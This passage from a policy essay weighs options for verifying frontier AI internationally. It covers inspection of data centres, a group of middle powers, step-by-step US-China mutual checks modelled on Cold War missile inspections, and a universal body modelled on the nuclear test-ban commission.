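- **Data centres.** A state can send inspectors to any site on its own territory. The Emirates could make operators keep records of large training runs and show them to the group. But the Emirates need American licences for their best chips, and the United States could stop granting them.

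The data centres are the most promising of these, because using them requires no threats. Members could open their own sites to each other's inspectors and find out which methods work. For the hypothetical developer, the group could read the meters in the Gulf and examine the servers in Ireland, but it could not see the safety tests in California or interview the people who ran them unless the developer cooperated and the US government allowed it.

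The group could also begin with developers in its own countries. France could offer Mistral's next model for a deep examination by testers from several countries, and Canada could offer Cohere's. Both companies signed the Paris Call. Their models are not the most dangerous, but Kenya would see how a foreign verifier behaves before it had to rely on one.

The governments that want an institution only partly overlap with those that have the strongest testers. Britain, France and Japan would first need to join the September group, or the group would need to settle for the cooperation those three countries agreed to in Paris. The EU would also need a legal way to accept the group's results, which the AI Act does not provide for frontier models.

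The group would leave out most of the people who know how to build the systems it wanted to check. It could become a good verifier of open-weight models and of European and Canadian models, but it could check the best closed models only if their developers volunteered.

### The United States and China checking each other

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

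After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails", though "we didn't get into the definition", quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. The two governments have not settled on a name for the subject either. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), announcing the same deal, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

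None of this is verification, since neither side can check what the other reports. But Cold War arms control also began with a hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of missiles. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They checked anything leaving the factory that was big enough to hold a banned missile. The arrangement lasted 13 years, and the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

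This is the best precedent for mutual checks between rivals. The two sides didn't trust each other or a third party, and they didn't need to, because each accepted foreign inspectors at its gate in return for posting its own at the other's. The inspectors also had a narrow question, which they could answer without learning how to build a better missile.

Discouragingly, 25 years passed between the hotline and the inspectors. Such arrangements also end when either side loses interest. Inspections under New START, a later treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

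The United States and China each have something the other needs. American companies design the best AI chips, and China supplies most of the rare earths that electronics and weapons makers need. Each could reward the other for opening its data centres. A sensible order would start with the steps that reveal least:

1. Agree on what counts as an incident, and on how quickly to report one.
2. Have testers from both countries run the same tests on an open-weight Chinese model and compare logs.
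3. Exchange lists of the largest data centres, with chip types left out at first.
4. Let each side visit a few of the listed sites.
5. Install monitoring devices that both sides have built and inspected.

The first two steps could happen in 2027. Export controls are an obstacle to the third, and the United States would probably have to promise not to use the lists to enforce those controls, or relax some of them in exchange. The instruments for the last step are still years away, and politics could stop the process earlier. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington could strain the two countries' truce.

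A deal between the two powers would leave out every other country. It might cap the size of training runs without requiring anyone to check whether a model gives sound medical advice in Swahili. The two might also agree to keep an embarrassing finding to themselves. Other countries could ask for a modest right in return for their support, such as a copy of every report on an incident that affects them. Britain might have more success in Manchester asking for those reports than asking to join the inspections.

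### A universal body

A body open to every state would have the broadest claim to legitimacy, but it would depend on its members to grant it access and carry out its penalties. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a UN member and would need special arrangements to take part.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how leading powers can hold up an outside verifier that needs their approval. Governments finished the treaty in 1996 and decided it would take effect only after 44 named countries ratified it. The United States and China signed, but neither has ratified. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, so its inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspected test site.

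But the members built the monitoring system without waiting for ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs about 300 stations around the world, including some in the United States and China, to detect explosions. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and every signatory can see the data. So a universal verifier can do useful work before the major powers accept its full authority, as long as the work doesn't require entering their territory without their consent.

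A preparatory commission for AI would learn less from outside a country than the nuclear-test-ban commission in Vienna, which can detect the shock wave from an underground explosion. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. The commission could still develop shared tests, examine every important open-weight model and train inspectors from countries that have none. If the United States and China later agreed to check each other, they could call on trained inspectors from other countries to settle their disagreements.

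The body could do more than that only if the two powers agreed first. Neither a vote in the General Assembly nor the signatures of a hundred other countries can replace their consent. The two powers would probably also demand lighter treatment than everyone else, as the five recognised nuclear powers got from the IAEA. Kenya and Brazil would then have to decide whether a verifier that treated countries unequally was better than none.

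The American objection to new institutions would not rule out using the international testing network, which the United States founded. Its members could give it the commission's technical work, but they would have to admit China. The United States might resist that, and China would have to join under rules that other countries wrote. Bessent already expects to compare testing methods with Chinese officials, so the two governments could jointly test one open-weight model and let the network's members read the logs. That step would be small enough that either government would be somewhat embarrassed to refuse it.
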